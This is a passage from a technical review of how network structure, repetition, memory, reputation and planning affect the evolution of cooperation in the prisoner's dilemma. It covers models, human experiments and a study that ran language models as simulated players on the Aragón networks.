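| 14 | 19.2 | 1.4 |

When payoffs are averaged, having more neighbours lowers tit-for-tat's chance of fixation, however long the relationships last. The apparent advantage of dense networks therefore comes from individuals playing more games, not from the networks' structure.

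### Players who plan ahead

All these models assume that players copy their neighbours. A player could instead work out which strategy will give the highest payoff. A player who looks only one round ahead always defects, because defecting gives a higher payoff in the next round whatever the neighbours do. Two models by overlapping groups of researchers therefore let players look several rounds ahead.

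*Direct Reciprocity and Model-Predictive Strategy Update Explain the Network Reciprocity* (Della Rossa, Dercole and Di Meglio, 2020) models players who either use tit-for-tat or always defect. After each round, each player has a small chance of reconsidering its strategy. A player that reconsiders adds up what it expects to earn over the next h rounds with each strategy, assuming that no neighbour changes strategy, and chooses the one with the higher total. A defector that switches to tit-for-tat begins by cooperating with all its neighbours.

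Consider a defector with k neighbours, only one of whom plays tit-for-tat, and let c = 1. Switching costs it 1 for each of its k − 1 defecting neighbours, but only in the first round. The tit-for-tat neighbour remembers its last defection and defects in that round, while the new tit-for-tat player cooperates. In the next round they exchange roles, and they continue to alternate. Over an even number of rounds, the player expects to gain (h/2)(b − 1) from this neighbour. Switching therefore pays if

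b/c > 1 + 2(k − 1)/h.

If h is odd, the last round adds one more cost without a benefit in return, and the threshold becomes 1 + 2k/(h − 1). The thresholds on regular networks are:

| Rounds planned ahead (h) | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | never |
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 |

When h is at least 3, one tit-for-tat player is enough to convert a whole regular network once b/c exceeds the threshold. When h = 2, tit-for-tat can spread but cannot take over permanently, because a new tit-for-tat player whose neighbours are about to cooperate can gain by switching back to defection and exploiting them once.

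In this model, only about half of all actions are cooperative even after every player has adopted tit-for-tat, because neighbours who switched at different times keep alternating between cooperation and defection. Della Rossa and colleagues solve this problem with a version of tit-for-tat that forgives a likely reciprocator once after switching. Its threshold is 1 + k/(h − 1), or 2 for k = 4 and h = 5.

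In simulations that started with a single tit-for-tat player on irregular networks of 1,000 players, doubling the mean degree from 4 to 8 raised the benefit needed for tit-for-tat to spread and to take over. Uneven degrees had only a small effect. Scale-free networks made it slightly easier for tit-for-tat to start spreading, because players with few neighbours risk little by switching to it. But they made a complete takeover harder, because a defecting hub that switches must first help many defectors.

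*Direct reciprocity and model-predictive rationality explain network reciprocity over social ties* (Dercole, Della Rossa and Piccardi, 2019) presents an earlier model in which cooperators respond to a defector by refusing to play for a few rounds, then try again in case the defector has changed. Let q be the long-run share of rounds in which a cooperator agrees to play with a neighbour who always defects.

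If a player has k neighbours, k_C of whom cooperate, cooperating earns it k_C(b − c) per round from those neighbours and costs it qc for each of the others. Defecting earns it qb from each cooperating neighbour. For a player who looks infinitely far ahead, cooperating is better if

b/c > 1 + (k/k_C) × q/(1 − q).

If players have a 5 percent chance of reconsidering after each round, q is about 0.20. A player on a ring with one cooperating neighbour then needs b/c above 1.51. In a star of 100 players, the hub needs b/c above 26 if one leaf cooperates, while a leaf attached to a cooperating hub needs b/c above 1.26.

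The hub's position therefore matters here too. Suppose the hub is the only cooperator and b/c is just above 1.51. Each leaf switches to cooperation when it reconsiders, and the hub keeps cooperating if at least half its leaves have switched before it reconsiders, which happens with probability slightly above one half.

Dercole and colleagues find that if the benefit is large enough, a lone cooperator with k neighbours starts a takeover with probability about 1 − 1/(k + 1). It fails mainly if it reconsiders its strategy before any neighbour does. With four neighbours, the probability is 0.8, far above the 1/N baseline for copying.

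They contrast this with simulations of unconditional cooperators under strong pairwise comparison. Cooperation disappeared even at b/c = 5,000 when 1 percent of players, at random positions, started as cooperators. These simulations change the cooperative strategy as well as the update rule, so the contrast does not show how much of the difference comes from planning. Within the planning model, cooperation fails if cooperators do not reciprocate or if players look only one round ahead.

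The σ rule does not apply to these models, since players do not copy one another and small differences in expected payoff fully determine their choices. Cooperation nevertheless requires a larger benefit when players have more neighbours, as it does under death-birth updating. In the planning models, this is because a player who starts cooperating risks being exploited by every neighbour who still defects. The models show that this effect does not require copying, but they do not show that people plan this way, because Dercole and colleagues chose the planning rule to represent rational decisions and did not derive it from observed behaviour.

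## Longer memory, many strategies and help passed on to others

When tit-for-tat competes only with constant defection, playing five rounds multiplies σ by five. But real populations also contain people who help everyone, people who retaliate and then forgive, and people who exploit anyone who lets them. Adding just the people who help everyone sharply reduces the effect of repetition.

### A rule for more than two strategies

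Tarnita, Wage and Nowak (2011), in *Multiple strategies in structured populations*, extended the σ rule to any number of strategies, n. As in the two-strategy theorem, copying mistakes keep every strategy present, and selection favours a strategy if its long-run average share of the population is above 1/n. Under weak selection, this happens if

σ₁(V − V̄) + (E − G) + σ₂(E − M) > 0.

| Symbol | Payoff |
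|---|---|
| V | What two players of this strategy earn from each other |
| V̄ | The average of V over all n strategies |
| E | What this strategy earns on average against all n strategies |
| G | What those strategies earn on average against it |
| M | The average of the whole payoff table |

Like σ, the coefficients σ₁ and σ₂ do not depend on the payoffs. They are also the same for any n, so values calculated for three strategies also apply to thirty. The first two terms average the strategy's separate contests with each rival. The last term compares the strategy with all its rivals at once, as if every strategy were equally common. With two strategies, the condition becomes the ordinary σ rule with σ = (2σ₁ + σ₂)/(2 + σ₂).

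One coefficient is enough when mistakes are very rare, because at most two strategies are present at a time. σ₂ then falls to zero, σ₁ equals the σ of the two-strategy game, and every value of σ from the earlier sections still applies. In a large well-mixed population, σ₁ is 1 and σ₂ is the average number of mistakes in N updates. Tarnita, Wage and Nowak conjecture that when mistakes are very frequent, the last term outweighs the others in many kinds of population, and the network no longer matters.

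Their example has three strategies: always cooperate, always defect and tit-for-tat. With rare mistakes and m rounds on average, the rule gives these conditions:

- Tit-for-tat has more than a third of the population if σm(b − c) > b + c.
- Unconditional cooperators have more than a third if σ(b − c) > b + c.
- Defectors have less than a third if [2m/(m + 1)]σ(b − c) > b + c.

The first is the condition for tit-for-tat against defection alone, and the second is the one-shot condition. Tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators always cooperate with each other and earn the same, so the share of each depends only on its contest with defectors. Defectors compete with both, and can win back from unconditional cooperators what they lose to tit-for-tat. For five rounds under death-birth updating, the thresholds for b/c are:

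| Network | Tit-for-tat above a third | Defectors below a third | Unconditional cooperators above a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large ring | 1.14 | 1.50 | 2 |
| Large regular network, k = 4 | 1.27 | 2.13 | 4 |
| Star | 1.50 | 4 | never |
| Complete network, 20 players | 1.57 | 5 | never |

At b/c = 2 on the regular network, tit-for-tat and defection each make up more than a third of the population, and unconditional cooperators make up less than a third.

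More rounds help only up to a point, because 2m/(m + 1) never exceeds 2. Even if the game never ends, defectors therefore make up more than a third of a large well-mixed population unless b/c is above 3. Tarnita, Wage and Nowak point out this limit and then add structure by dividing players into sets, such as islands or clubs. Players interact only within their set but can copy anyone, and someone who copies a player usually joins that player's set.

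If b = 2, c = 1 and, on average, one copier in every 2N moves to a random set instead, neither repetition nor structure is enough on its own. Even with infinitely many sets, the published threshold implies a σ of 12/7, so relationships must last more than seven rounds. Sets help most when players move between them at an intermediate rate. If almost nobody moves, the whole population ends up in one set, and if everyone moves constantly, members of a set are no more alike than players in different sets.

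### Whole families of strategies

A different choice of three strategies might change the answer, so *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, by Ketian Sun, Qi Su and Long Wang, considers entire families of strategies. In the reactive-1 family, a player's move depends only on the partner's last move. This family has four rules: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and reverse tit-for-tat, which does the opposite of what the partner just did. Each can open with either move, which makes eight strategies. Memory-1 players also respond to their own last move. They distinguish four possible last rounds, so their family has 16 rules and, with either opening move, 32 strategies.

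Neighbours play the repeated game along each tie, average their payoffs and update by the death-birth rule, with an occasional switch to a random strategy from the family. Sun and colleagues ask when more than half of all moves in the population are cooperative. Under weak selection, the threshold for b/c is

(Lτ + 1)/(τ + L).

Here τ is the network's critical ratio in the one-shot game. The indicator L depends on the family of strategies, the number of rounds and the error rate, but not on the network. In an endless game without errors, L is 5 for reactive-1 strategies and 529/239, or about 2.21, for memory-1 strategies.

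The formula is simpler in terms of σ. Substituting (σ + 1)/(σ − 1) for τ, and converting the resulting threshold back into a structure coefficient, gives

σ × (L + 1)/(L − 1).

Repetition therefore multiplies σ by 1.5 in the reactive-1 family and by about 2.65 in the memory-1 family. The thresholds are:

| Network | One-shot game | Reactive-1 | Memory-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large ring | 2 | 1.57 | 1.29 |
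| Large regular network, k = 4 | 4 | 2.33 | 1.59 |
| Measured Facebook network | 48.5 | 4.55 | 2.14 |
| Star | never | 5 | 2.21 |
| Complete network, 20 players | never | 6.71 | 2.45 |

The threshold is L on the star, where σ is 1, and below L on any network with a positive one-shot critical ratio.

Networks that favour spite in the one-shot game can also support cooperation in the repeated game if τ is below −L. A complete network meets this condition with more than six players in the reactive-1 family and more than three in the memory-1 family. Sun and colleagues checked their thresholds by simulating 50 players on random regular and scale-free networks with an average of 10 or 30 neighbours. On the regular network with 30 neighbours, τ is −144, so no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation in the one-shot game. For the repeated game, the formula gives thresholds of 5.17 and 2.24,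 which the simulations matched.

### Why the factor is only 1.5

The many-strategy rule explains the reactive-1 result. Under weak selection, each strategy's share differs from 1/8 in proportion to the left side of the rule. To find the effect on cooperation, we weight each strategy's gain or loss by how often two of its players cooperate with each other. In an endless game, this rate is 1 for unconditional cooperators and tit-for-tat players who open with cooperation, 0 for defectors and tit-for-tat players who open with defection, and ½ for reverse tit-for-tat.

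Two players with the same strategy each earn b − c multiplied by this rate. Six of the eight rates differ from the average by ½, so the squared differences add up to 6 × ¼ = 1.5. This sum is the weight on σ(b − c).

Encounters between different strategies work against cooperation. Four of the eight strategies exploit unconditional cooperators, earning b + c more per round than they do: the two that always defect and the two versions of reverse tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat players earn the same as any partner in the long run, and reverse tit-for-tat players lose as much to defectors as they gain from cooperators. Adding up these contests gives b + c a weight of 1, so more than half of all moves are cooperative if 1.5σ(b − c) > b + c.

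The same calculation works for games of any length. The table compares the factors by which repetition multiplies σ. In the first column, the criterion is that tit-for-tat beats its rival. In the second, it is that defectors make up less than a third, and in the last, that most moves are cooperative.

| Expected rounds | Tit-for-tat and defection | With unconditional cooperation added | All reactive-1 strategies |
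|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.27 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.67 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.82 | 1.51 |
| Endless | no limit | 2 | 1.50 |

Repetition helps cooperation far less in a mixed population than in a contest between only tit-for-tat and defection. That contest leaves out unconditional cooperators, whom defectors exploit in every round. Sun and colleagues report that reactive-1 strategies support cooperation best at about ten expected rounds and slightly less well in longer games. The table shows how small this effect is.

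### Errors and longer memory

In an endless game, any rate of error removes the whole advantage of deterministic reactive-1 strategies. When Sun and colleagues give each intended move a small probability of being reversed, L jumps from 5 to infinity, so repetition leaves σ unchanged.

Tit-for-tat causes the jump. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, they begin to alternate between cooperation and defection. A second mistake can leave them both defecting or restore full cooperation. Over an endless game, they cooperate half the time, regardless of their first moves. Only unconditional cooperators and defectors then differ from the average, and adding up their gains and losses gives the same condition as in the one-shot game. The jump occurs because even the rarest mistakes have time to affect the outcome of an endless game. In a ten-round game, an error rate of one in a million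 would make almost no difference.

Memory-1 strategies cope better with rare errors. Their L stays positive at low error rates but turns negative at high ones, where repetition makes cooperation harder than in the one-shot game. If players respond probabilistically rather than deterministically, L rises steadily with the error rate in both families.

Longer memory lowers L in endless games without errors, so it supports cooperation. Memory-n strategies, which use both players' last n moves, have a lower L than reactive-n strategies, which use only the partner's. But in short relationships there is little history to remember, and strategies with shorter memories do better. Reactive-1 strategies also do better than memory-1 strategies when errors are frequent or relationships are short.

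Sun and colleagues find that reactive families can be more robust to errors than memory families, and that deterministic families usually support cooperation better than random ones. These findings go against the reputations of two well-known strategies. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. It copes well with errors and needs to remember its own move, so researchers have often taken it as evidence that memory-1 strategies suit noisy conditions. Generous tit-for-tat sometimes forgives a defection, and its success suggested that some randomness helps.

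These comparisons are between families, and a family that compares poorly may still contain a good strategy. L describes a population in which every strategy in the family is equally likely to appear by mistake. Players who remember two rounds can distinguish 16 histories, which allows 65,536 deterministic rules, most of which no person would ever adopt. A low L for this family does not mean that a player who remembers two rounds would displace one who remembers only one, because the two families never compete. William Press and Freeman Dyson earlier concluded that a longer memory gives a player no advantage over an opponent with a short one. Sun and colleagues present their result as a challenge to that view, but the two findings can both be true.

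L also applies only to weak selection. *Evolution of cooperation in multichannel games on multiplex networks* (2024) simulates players who play two games at once and can base their moves in one on what happens in the other. Under weak selection, constant defection and a tit-for-tat strategy that links the games were both common, with or without a network. Under strong selection, with a benefit of 4 in the first game, defectors took over the well-mixed population. On the networks, a mixture of the linked strategy and unconditional cooperation won, and 99 percent of moves were cooperative. When the benefit was only 1.5, defectors won with or without a network.

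### Cycles of cooperation and defection

A fixed family of strategies still limits which ones can appear. *Direct reciprocity in structured populations* (van Veelen, García and colleagues, 2012) allows any strategy that can be carried out by a finite state automaton, a simple machine that moves between a limited number of internal states depending on what has happened in the game. In well-mixed populations, it finds that cooperation and defection replace each other endlessly, with defection substantially more frequent.

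Van Veelen and colleagues call the cause indirect invasion. In a population of tit-for-tat players, an unconditional cooperator does exactly as well as everyone else, so its strategy can become common by chance. Defectors cannot invade tit-for-tat directly, but they can invade once enough players are unconditional cooperators, who don't retaliate. With b = 3, c = 1 and five rounds, unconditional cooperators must exceed 58 percent of the population for defectors to invade.

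The same process can displace defection. A player who defects first and then plays tit-for-tat behaves exactly like a defector when surrounded by defectors. If such players become common by chance, a more cooperative strategy can invade. These replacements continue endlessly, so no strategy wins for good, which gives García and van Veelen's *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018) its title.

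Van Veelen and colleagues then add assortment, the tendency of players to meet others with their own strategy. *Repeated games with partner choice* (2025) defines it as r, the probability that a player with a given strategy meets another player with that strategy, minus the probability that a player with a different strategy meets one. With only a little assortment, repeated games lead to high levels of cooperation, and most cooperators use conditional strategies.

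In a calculation with three strategies, a little assortment has a large effect. With the same payoffs as before, a rare tit-for-tat player among defectors meets another with probability r and earns 10, and otherwise earns −1. Its average payoff is positive if 10r > 1 − r, or r > 1/11. Rare defectors also meet each other with probability r but earn nothing from those meetings, so they need more players to exploit in their other meetings.

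| Assortment (r) | Can tit-for-tat invade defectors directly? | Share of unconditional cooperators that lets defectors invade |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | 58% |
| 0.1 | yes | 68% |
| 0.2 | yes | 79% |
| 0.3 | yes | 94% |
| Above 1/3 | yes | none is enough |

Cooperation needs r to be above c/b, or 1/3, when interactions are not repeated. Under repetition, an r of 0.1 is enough for tit-for-tat to invade without chance changes in the population first, and it also makes the cooperative population harder to undermine. These figures illustrate the mechanism with far fewer strategies than van Veelen and colleagues studied.

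Even a fairly dense network can supply this much assortment. *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs* gives a weak-selection counterpart of r, (σ − 1)/(σ + 1), which is 1 divided by the critical ratio. On a large regular network under death-birth updating, it equals 1/k, so ten neighbours per player correspond to an r of 0.1. Partner choice can also create assortment. In *Repeated games with partner choice*, cooperators stay with each other and leave defectors, so when defectors are common, a defector looking for a partner mostly finds other defectors.

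### Help that reaches a third party

Players can also reciprocate towards someone other than the person who helped them. In upstream reciprocity, a player who has received help then helps someone else. In downstream reciprocity, players help those with a reputation for helping others.

The σ rule does not directly cover either kind. In the proof by Tarnita, Wage and Nowak, as in the proof of the original rule, each player's payoff comes from a table of what each strategy earns against every other strategy. If players pass help on, what Ana receives from Ben depends on whether someone helped Ben earlier, and that person may never meet Ana. A particular network can still have a critical ratio, because every payoff is a sum of benefits and costs, but putting σ into the two-player formula does not give that ratio.

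Van Doorn and Taborsky (2011), in *The Evolution of Generalized Reciprocity on Social Interaction Networks*, model upstream reciprocity as a walk through the network. An altruist helps a random neighbour. If that neighbour is also an altruist, it helps one of its own neighbours at random, and the chain continues until it reaches a defector. Let v be the average number of times that a chain returns to an altruist who has passed it on. Selection favours altruists if

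b/c > 1 + 1/v.

When altruists are rare, v is roughly their share of the population divided by k, the number of neighbours per player, because the neighbour who receives the help must be an altruist and must then choose the original helper from among its k neighbours. A lone altruist never gets anything back, so selection always opposes altruists until they reach a critical share. On the dolphin network from the earlier section, this share is 92 percent when b/c is 2.5, 71 percent when it is 5 and 44 percent when it is 10.

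Altruists did well in the simulations at b/c = 5, even though the critical share was 71 percent. The population switched from defection to altruism after about 11,400 generations on average, and back after about 37,300. Altruists made up 75 percent of the population in the long run. A few altruists among defectors lose little, because chains of help stop at once, so they can become common by chance. Once altruists are common, chains are long, and defectors lose much more from being unable to continue them.

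Networks made up of separate communities protect altruists further. A defector in one community ends the chains of help there, but rarely receives help that starts elsewhere. Van Doorn and Taborsky measure this protection by how long a random walk takes to reach a given individual. In most of the 19 vertebrate networks they analysed, from fish to primates, the walk took longer than on random networks with similar numbers of ties. The exceptions were a grooming network of collared mangabeys, a second dolphin network and a colony of Bechstein's bats. The bats form two clear communities, but help passes easily between them because they are linked by one bat, which has more ties than any other.

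Van Doorn and Taborsky's model separates the effect of the network from the clustering that σ measures. It places each generation's offspring at random positions, so neighbours are no more alike than strangers. In the one-shot donation game, unconditional cooperators would fail on all of these networks, however large the benefit. Upstream reciprocity still does better on some networks than on others, because they differ in how often help returns to the individual who gave it.

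### Reputations on a network

Downstream reciprocity also depends on how people judge one another. Sasaki, Yamamoto and colleagues (2017), in *The Evolution of Reputation-Based Cooperation in Regular Networks*, simulated 400 players on a ring in which each was linked to its nearest 2 to 400 neighbours. Some always cooperated, some always defected, and discriminators helped only players whom they considered good. The simulations compared four rules for judging a donor:

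| Rule | Helps a good player | Refuses a good player | Helps a bad player | Refuses a bad player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |

Without discriminators, cooperation failed however many neighbours each player had, as expected under the simulations' pairwise-comparison updating. When everyone shared the same opinion of each player, stern judging and simple standing led to full cooperation if the benefit of cooperation was large. Shunning reached a cooperation rate of at most about 0.6, while image scoring reached about 0.8 but failed on dense networks.

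When each player formed a private opinion, with a 1 percent chance of error, simple standing still led to full cooperation under a wide range of conditions. Cooperation under shunning fell to at most 0.2. Stern judging now led to cooperation only when benefits were large and players had few neighbours, and cooperation otherwise fell to zero. This is probably because, under both shunning and stern judging, anyone who helps a "bad" player also becomes "bad", so a disagreement about one person can create disagreements about everyone who helps that person.

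The effect of the number of neighbours is less clear. Sasaki and colleagues write that under shared opinions, stern judging and simple standing need a larger benefit when players have fewer neighbours, but they also write that sparse networks make cooperation easier to establish.

Dubey and Chakraborty (2026), in *Upstream reciprocity versus downstream reciprocity*, placed upstream reciprocators, downstream reciprocators and defectors together on random regular networks. Upstream players help if they were helped the last time they were a recipient. Downstream players help anyone whose last action was to help. The benefit is ten times the cost, and each pair of neighbours meets only about once per generation, which leaves little room for direct reciprocity. The table shows the number of neighbours at which upstream players were most common in populations of 150.

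| How the population changes between generations | Upstream players and defectors only | With downstream players |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone updates, and all moods and reputations reset | 3 | 4 |
| About a tenth update, and all moods and reputations reset | 2 | about 5 |
| About a tenth update, and only theirs reset | 3 | 3 |

Three neighbours are best in two of the three versions without downstream players. On a ring, a group of upstream players has a defector at each end. If the whole population updates at once, such groups break up before they can grow, and upstream players are very rare. With a third neighbour, groups can branch and keep some members away from defectors. With more than three, the whole group is exposed again. If only a tenth of the players update at once and all moods reset, groups on a ring last longer and have only two exposed ends, so the ring becomes the best network.

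In the version where only the updating players' moods reset, upstream players are common even on dense networks without downstream players, but hardly anyone cooperates. Most upstream players have met a defector and stopped helping, so they earn about as much as defectors and selection barely acts against them. The structure coefficient σ compares how common the strategies are, so it would not reveal how little cooperation there is.

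Adding downstream players raised cooperation under all three versions. It also made upstream players more common when all reputations reset each generation. When old reputations persisted, upstream players who had stopped helping kept their bad reputations. Downstream players could not tell them from defectors, so they refused to help either group. Downstream players became the dominant group on most networks.

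## Experiments with people and with language models

The results so far concern model players who follow a fixed rule, usually copying their neighbours. Researchers have also paid people to play a prisoner's dilemma on networks for many rounds. These experiments measure how many players cooperate in each round, not fixation. A neutral newcomer that takes over a ring of 24 players needs 2,300 updates on average to do so, but 24 people who play 15 rounds make only 360 decisions. Many players also cooperate from the first round, so the experiments never follow a single cooperator spreading among defectors.

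### A lattice where the theory predicts cooperation

Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) ran the largest of these experiments, reported in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*. They recruited 1,229 students aged 17 and 18 from 42 schools in Aragón, Spain. Of these, 625 played on a 25 × 25 square lattice with opposite edges joined, so everyone had four neighbours. The other 604 played on a heterogeneous network, where players had between 2 and 16 neighbours. In each round, a student either cooperated with all neighbours or defected against all. Two cooperators earned 7 units each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and anyone facing a defector earned nothing.

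With R = 7, S = 0, T = 10 and P = 0, the σ rule becomes

7σ > 10,

so cooperation requires σ above 10/7, or 1.43. For a regular network with k = 4 and N = 625, the exact formula under death-birth updating gives

σ = (5 × 625 − 16)/(3 × 625) = 1.66.

The left side of the rule is then 11.6, which exceeds 10, so the theory predicts that selection favours cooperation. The matching donation game has b = 8.5 and c = 1.5, which gives a ratio b/c of 5.67, above the critical ratio of 4.04 for this lattice. In a well-mixed population σ is just below 1, so the same payoffs favour defection.

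Players in the heterogeneous network had 3.13 neighbours on average. Under the earlier approximation for uneven networks, the critical ratio is at most about 3.2 for any network with that average and this range of degrees. The approximation therefore predicts cooperation there too.

The students played 51 rounds with the same neighbours. Cooperation began at around 60 percent, dropped quickly to about 40 percent and then fell slowly to about 30 percent. The curves for the two networks were nearly identical. The students then played 59 control rounds in which the software gave them new neighbours each round, and cooperation was low from the start.

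The same students played this control after 51 rounds of watching cooperation decline, which weakens the comparison. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, analysed an experiment that used separate groups for fixed and changing positions. Its 400 players were split into 15 groups that stayed in place on a lattice and 10 groups whose members changed positions after each interaction. Fixed positions did not promote cooperation in this experiment either.

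The payoffs in Aragón came from an earlier lattice experiment by Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), reported in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, where each player had eight neighbours. With k = 8, σ is at most 1.29, so the theory predicts defection. With the four neighbours used in Aragón, it predicts cooperation, but cooperation fell to a low level in both experiments.

### What people responded to

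Death-birth updating assumes that people tend to copy neighbours who are doing well. The students could have copied this way, because their screens showed what each neighbour had chosen and earned per link. But Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found that differences in earnings did not predict a student's next choice.

Whether a student cooperated depended on the student's own last move and the share of neighbours who had just cooperated. Students who had cooperated were more likely to do so again when more of their neighbours had cooperated. Among students who had defected, the neighbours' behaviour mattered much less and, if anything, had the opposite effect. The researchers call this pattern moody conditional cooperation. As a check, they randomly moved the students' records to other positions a million times, and the apparent influence of the neighbours disappeared.

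Some students hardly responded to their neighbours. A few cooperated in more than 70 percent of rounds, and a sizable group did so in fewer than 20 percent.

This behaviour removes the mechanism that σ describes. A cluster of cooperators may earn more than the defectors around it, but this gives cooperation no advantage if nobody acts on the difference. Four of the same researchers had predicted the result on these grounds in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012). They simulated players who behaved as people had in earlier experiments, and found the same level of cooperation on very different networks and in a well-mixed population.

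Even if the students had copied successful neighbours, the prediction of cooperation would have depended on how they did so. If they had also weighed their own success, as in imitation updating, the critical ratio on a large lattice would have been k + 2 = 6, just above the game's 5.67. Under pairwise comparison, no ratio would have been high enough to favour cooperation.

There was also no reason for selection to be weak, because the students' pay depended on their earnings and the differences in earnings were large. With four cooperating neighbours, a defector earned 40 units in a round and a cooperator earned 28.

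### Rings on which cooperation lasted

In theory, networks help only when the benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c, exceeds the number of neighbours, k. In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) argued instead that the failures arose because most experiments had not met this condition. In six earlier experiments, the ratio or its equivalent ranged from 2 to 5.67 and never exceeded k.

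They therefore tested the condition directly. They arranged players in a ring, each with k/2 neighbours on each side. A cooperator gave up 10 points per neighbour, and each neighbour received 20, 40 or 60 points.

The first experiment placed 109 people at Yale on rings of about eight players, with b/c = 6 and k = 2. In seven sessions the players kept their positions for 50 rounds, and in six sessions the software reshuffled them every round. Cooperation stayed high on the fixed rings and declined on the reshuffled ones, and the difference was statistically significant in the second half of the game (P = 0.039).

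For the second experiment, Rand and colleagues recruited 1,163 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. They combined three values of b/c with three values of k, and ran four sessions of 15 rounds for each combination, with 24 players on average.

| | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b/c = 2 | equal | below | below |
| b/c = 4 | above | equal | below |
| b/c = 6 | above | above | equal |

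In the three combinations with b/c above k, cooperation fell at first and then levelled off, while in the others it kept falling. By the last round, cooperation was higher where b/c exceeded k than where the two were equal (P = 0.034), but it did not differ significantly between combinations with b/c equal to k and those with b/c below k. When the software reshuffled the players, cooperation declined even with b/c above k.

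The condition b/c > k is exact only for very large networks. With 24 players, the exact thresholds are 2.2 for k = 2 and 5.5 for k = 4, so the three successful combinations exceed them on average. But a ratio of 6 with k = 4 is not enough in groups of 20 or fewer, and some sessions had only 15 players. This combination had the highest final cooperation of the three, even though it exceeded its threshold by the smallest margin. The condition therefore predicted which combinations would succeed, but not how much people would cooperate.

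The players' positions fitted the theory better. When b/c exceeded k, cooperators had a larger share of cooperating neighbours than defectors, and no such clusters formed in the other conditions. Clustering also reduced the defectors' earnings advantage, which was significant when b/c was at or below k but not when it was above (P = 0.152). Cooperators did not clearly earn more than defectors, which is consistent with cooperation holding steady rather than spreading.

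Players also switched strategy spontaneously, which breaks up clusters and raises the b/c ratio that cooperation needs. When b/c exceeded k, cooperators surrounded by cooperators defected 5.1 percent of the time, while defectors surrounded by defectors switched to cooperation 17.4 percent of the time. Rand and colleagues calculate that with mistakes at the 5.1 percent rate, cooperation needs a ratio above 3.35 for k = 2 and 4.99 for k = 4, and their conditions met these thresholds. The σ theorem assumes that mistakes produce both strategies equally often, and the calculation uses the more favourable of the two observed rates.

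### Why the two results differ

The lattice in Aragón met the condition, with an equivalent ratio of 5.67 and four neighbours. Rand and colleagues reply that Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues ran only one session on each network, which gives two independent observations however many students took part. The two sessions did agree closely. Rand and colleagues also suggest that high-school students may have experimented more than older players, but nobody has tested this. The designs differ in several other ways.

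| | Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues | Rand and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | Lattice and heterogeneous network | Rings with k = 2, 4 or 6 |
| Players per session | 625 and 604 | About 8 and 24 |
| Sessions | One per network | 13 and 48 |
| Rounds with fixed neighbours | 51 | 50 and 15 |
| Reshuffled control | Same players, afterwards | Separate sessions |
| Cost of cooperating with a defector | None | 10 points |

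The studies differ in too many ways to tell why their results disagree. Rand's result does show that fixed positions can sustain cooperation among people. It is weaker evidence that people copy successful neighbours, because other kinds of behaviour lead to the same condition.

Rand and colleagues point out one of them. A cooperator pays kc in total and receives b from each cooperating neighbour, so if b/c > k, a single cooperating neighbour covers the cost. People willing to cooperate as long as they do not lose by it would therefore follow the same rule without copying anyone. This explanation also has trouble with the lattice, where most students defected even though cooperators earned 0 from a defector and so could never lose anything.

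Ezaki and Masuda (2017), in *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, propose that people learn from their own payoffs. Each player in their model starts with a 0.8 probability of cooperating and has an aspiration level A, the payoff per neighbour that it finds satisfactory. The player becomes more likely to repeat its last move after a payoff above A, and less likely after a payoff below A.

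A cooperator with j cooperating neighbours earns jb/k − c per neighbour. With b = 6, c = 1, k = 2 and A = 1, one cooperating neighbour gives it 2, and its probability of cooperating rises from 0.80 to 0.84. With b = 2, the same cooperator earns 0, and the probability falls to 0.64. In general, one cooperating neighbour is enough to encourage further cooperation if

b/k > c + A.

When A is 0, this is exactly b/c > k.

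In simulations on rings, fixed positions raised cooperation well above the reshuffled level only when b/c was large and k was small, as in Rand's experiments. When b/c was 2, fixed positions made little difference, which is consistent with most of the earlier failures. According to Ezaki and Masuda, this type of learning also produces moody conditional cooperation. They attribute the failures to low benefit-to-cost ratios, but the equivalent ratio on the lattice was 5.67, which is not low, and they did not simulate the lattice payoffs.

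A later experiment, *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (2023), also found that cooperation declined on fixed networks. Cooperation initially averaged 69.5 percent across all conditions. After 15 rounds, it was 42.8 percent in groups with fixed ties and 57.0 percent in groups that received random recommendations for changing their ties. The review *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* (2021) concludes that networks do not in themselves support or inhibit cooperation, because their effect depends on how individuals update their strategies.

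### Language models on the Aragón networks

Some researchers hope to use language models in place of human participants. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) tests this on the networks from Aragón. The team, which includes two of the original experimenters, put a copy of a language model at every position, with the same payoffs as the students. Each copy received its neighbours' last moves and earnings and chose "green" or "brown", labels intended to keep it from recognising the prisoner's dilemma.

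They compared nine open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on the lattice. Average cooperation varied widely. A version of Llama 4, llama4:16x17b, came closest to the students, and the team used it for the remaining tests. Its cooperation also fell early, then stabilised at similar levels on the lattice and the heterogeneous network.

The table gives the average cooperation rate in percent. The spread is the standard deviation between individuals, in percentage points.

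| Network | Students, average | Students, spread | Llama 4, average | Llama 4, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed | 36.8 | 17.0 | 29.1 | 6.9 |
| Heterogeneous, fixed | 40.5 | 15.8 | 31.4 | 14.8 |
| Lattice, reshuffled | 29.2 | 20.9 | 23.8 | 4.7 |
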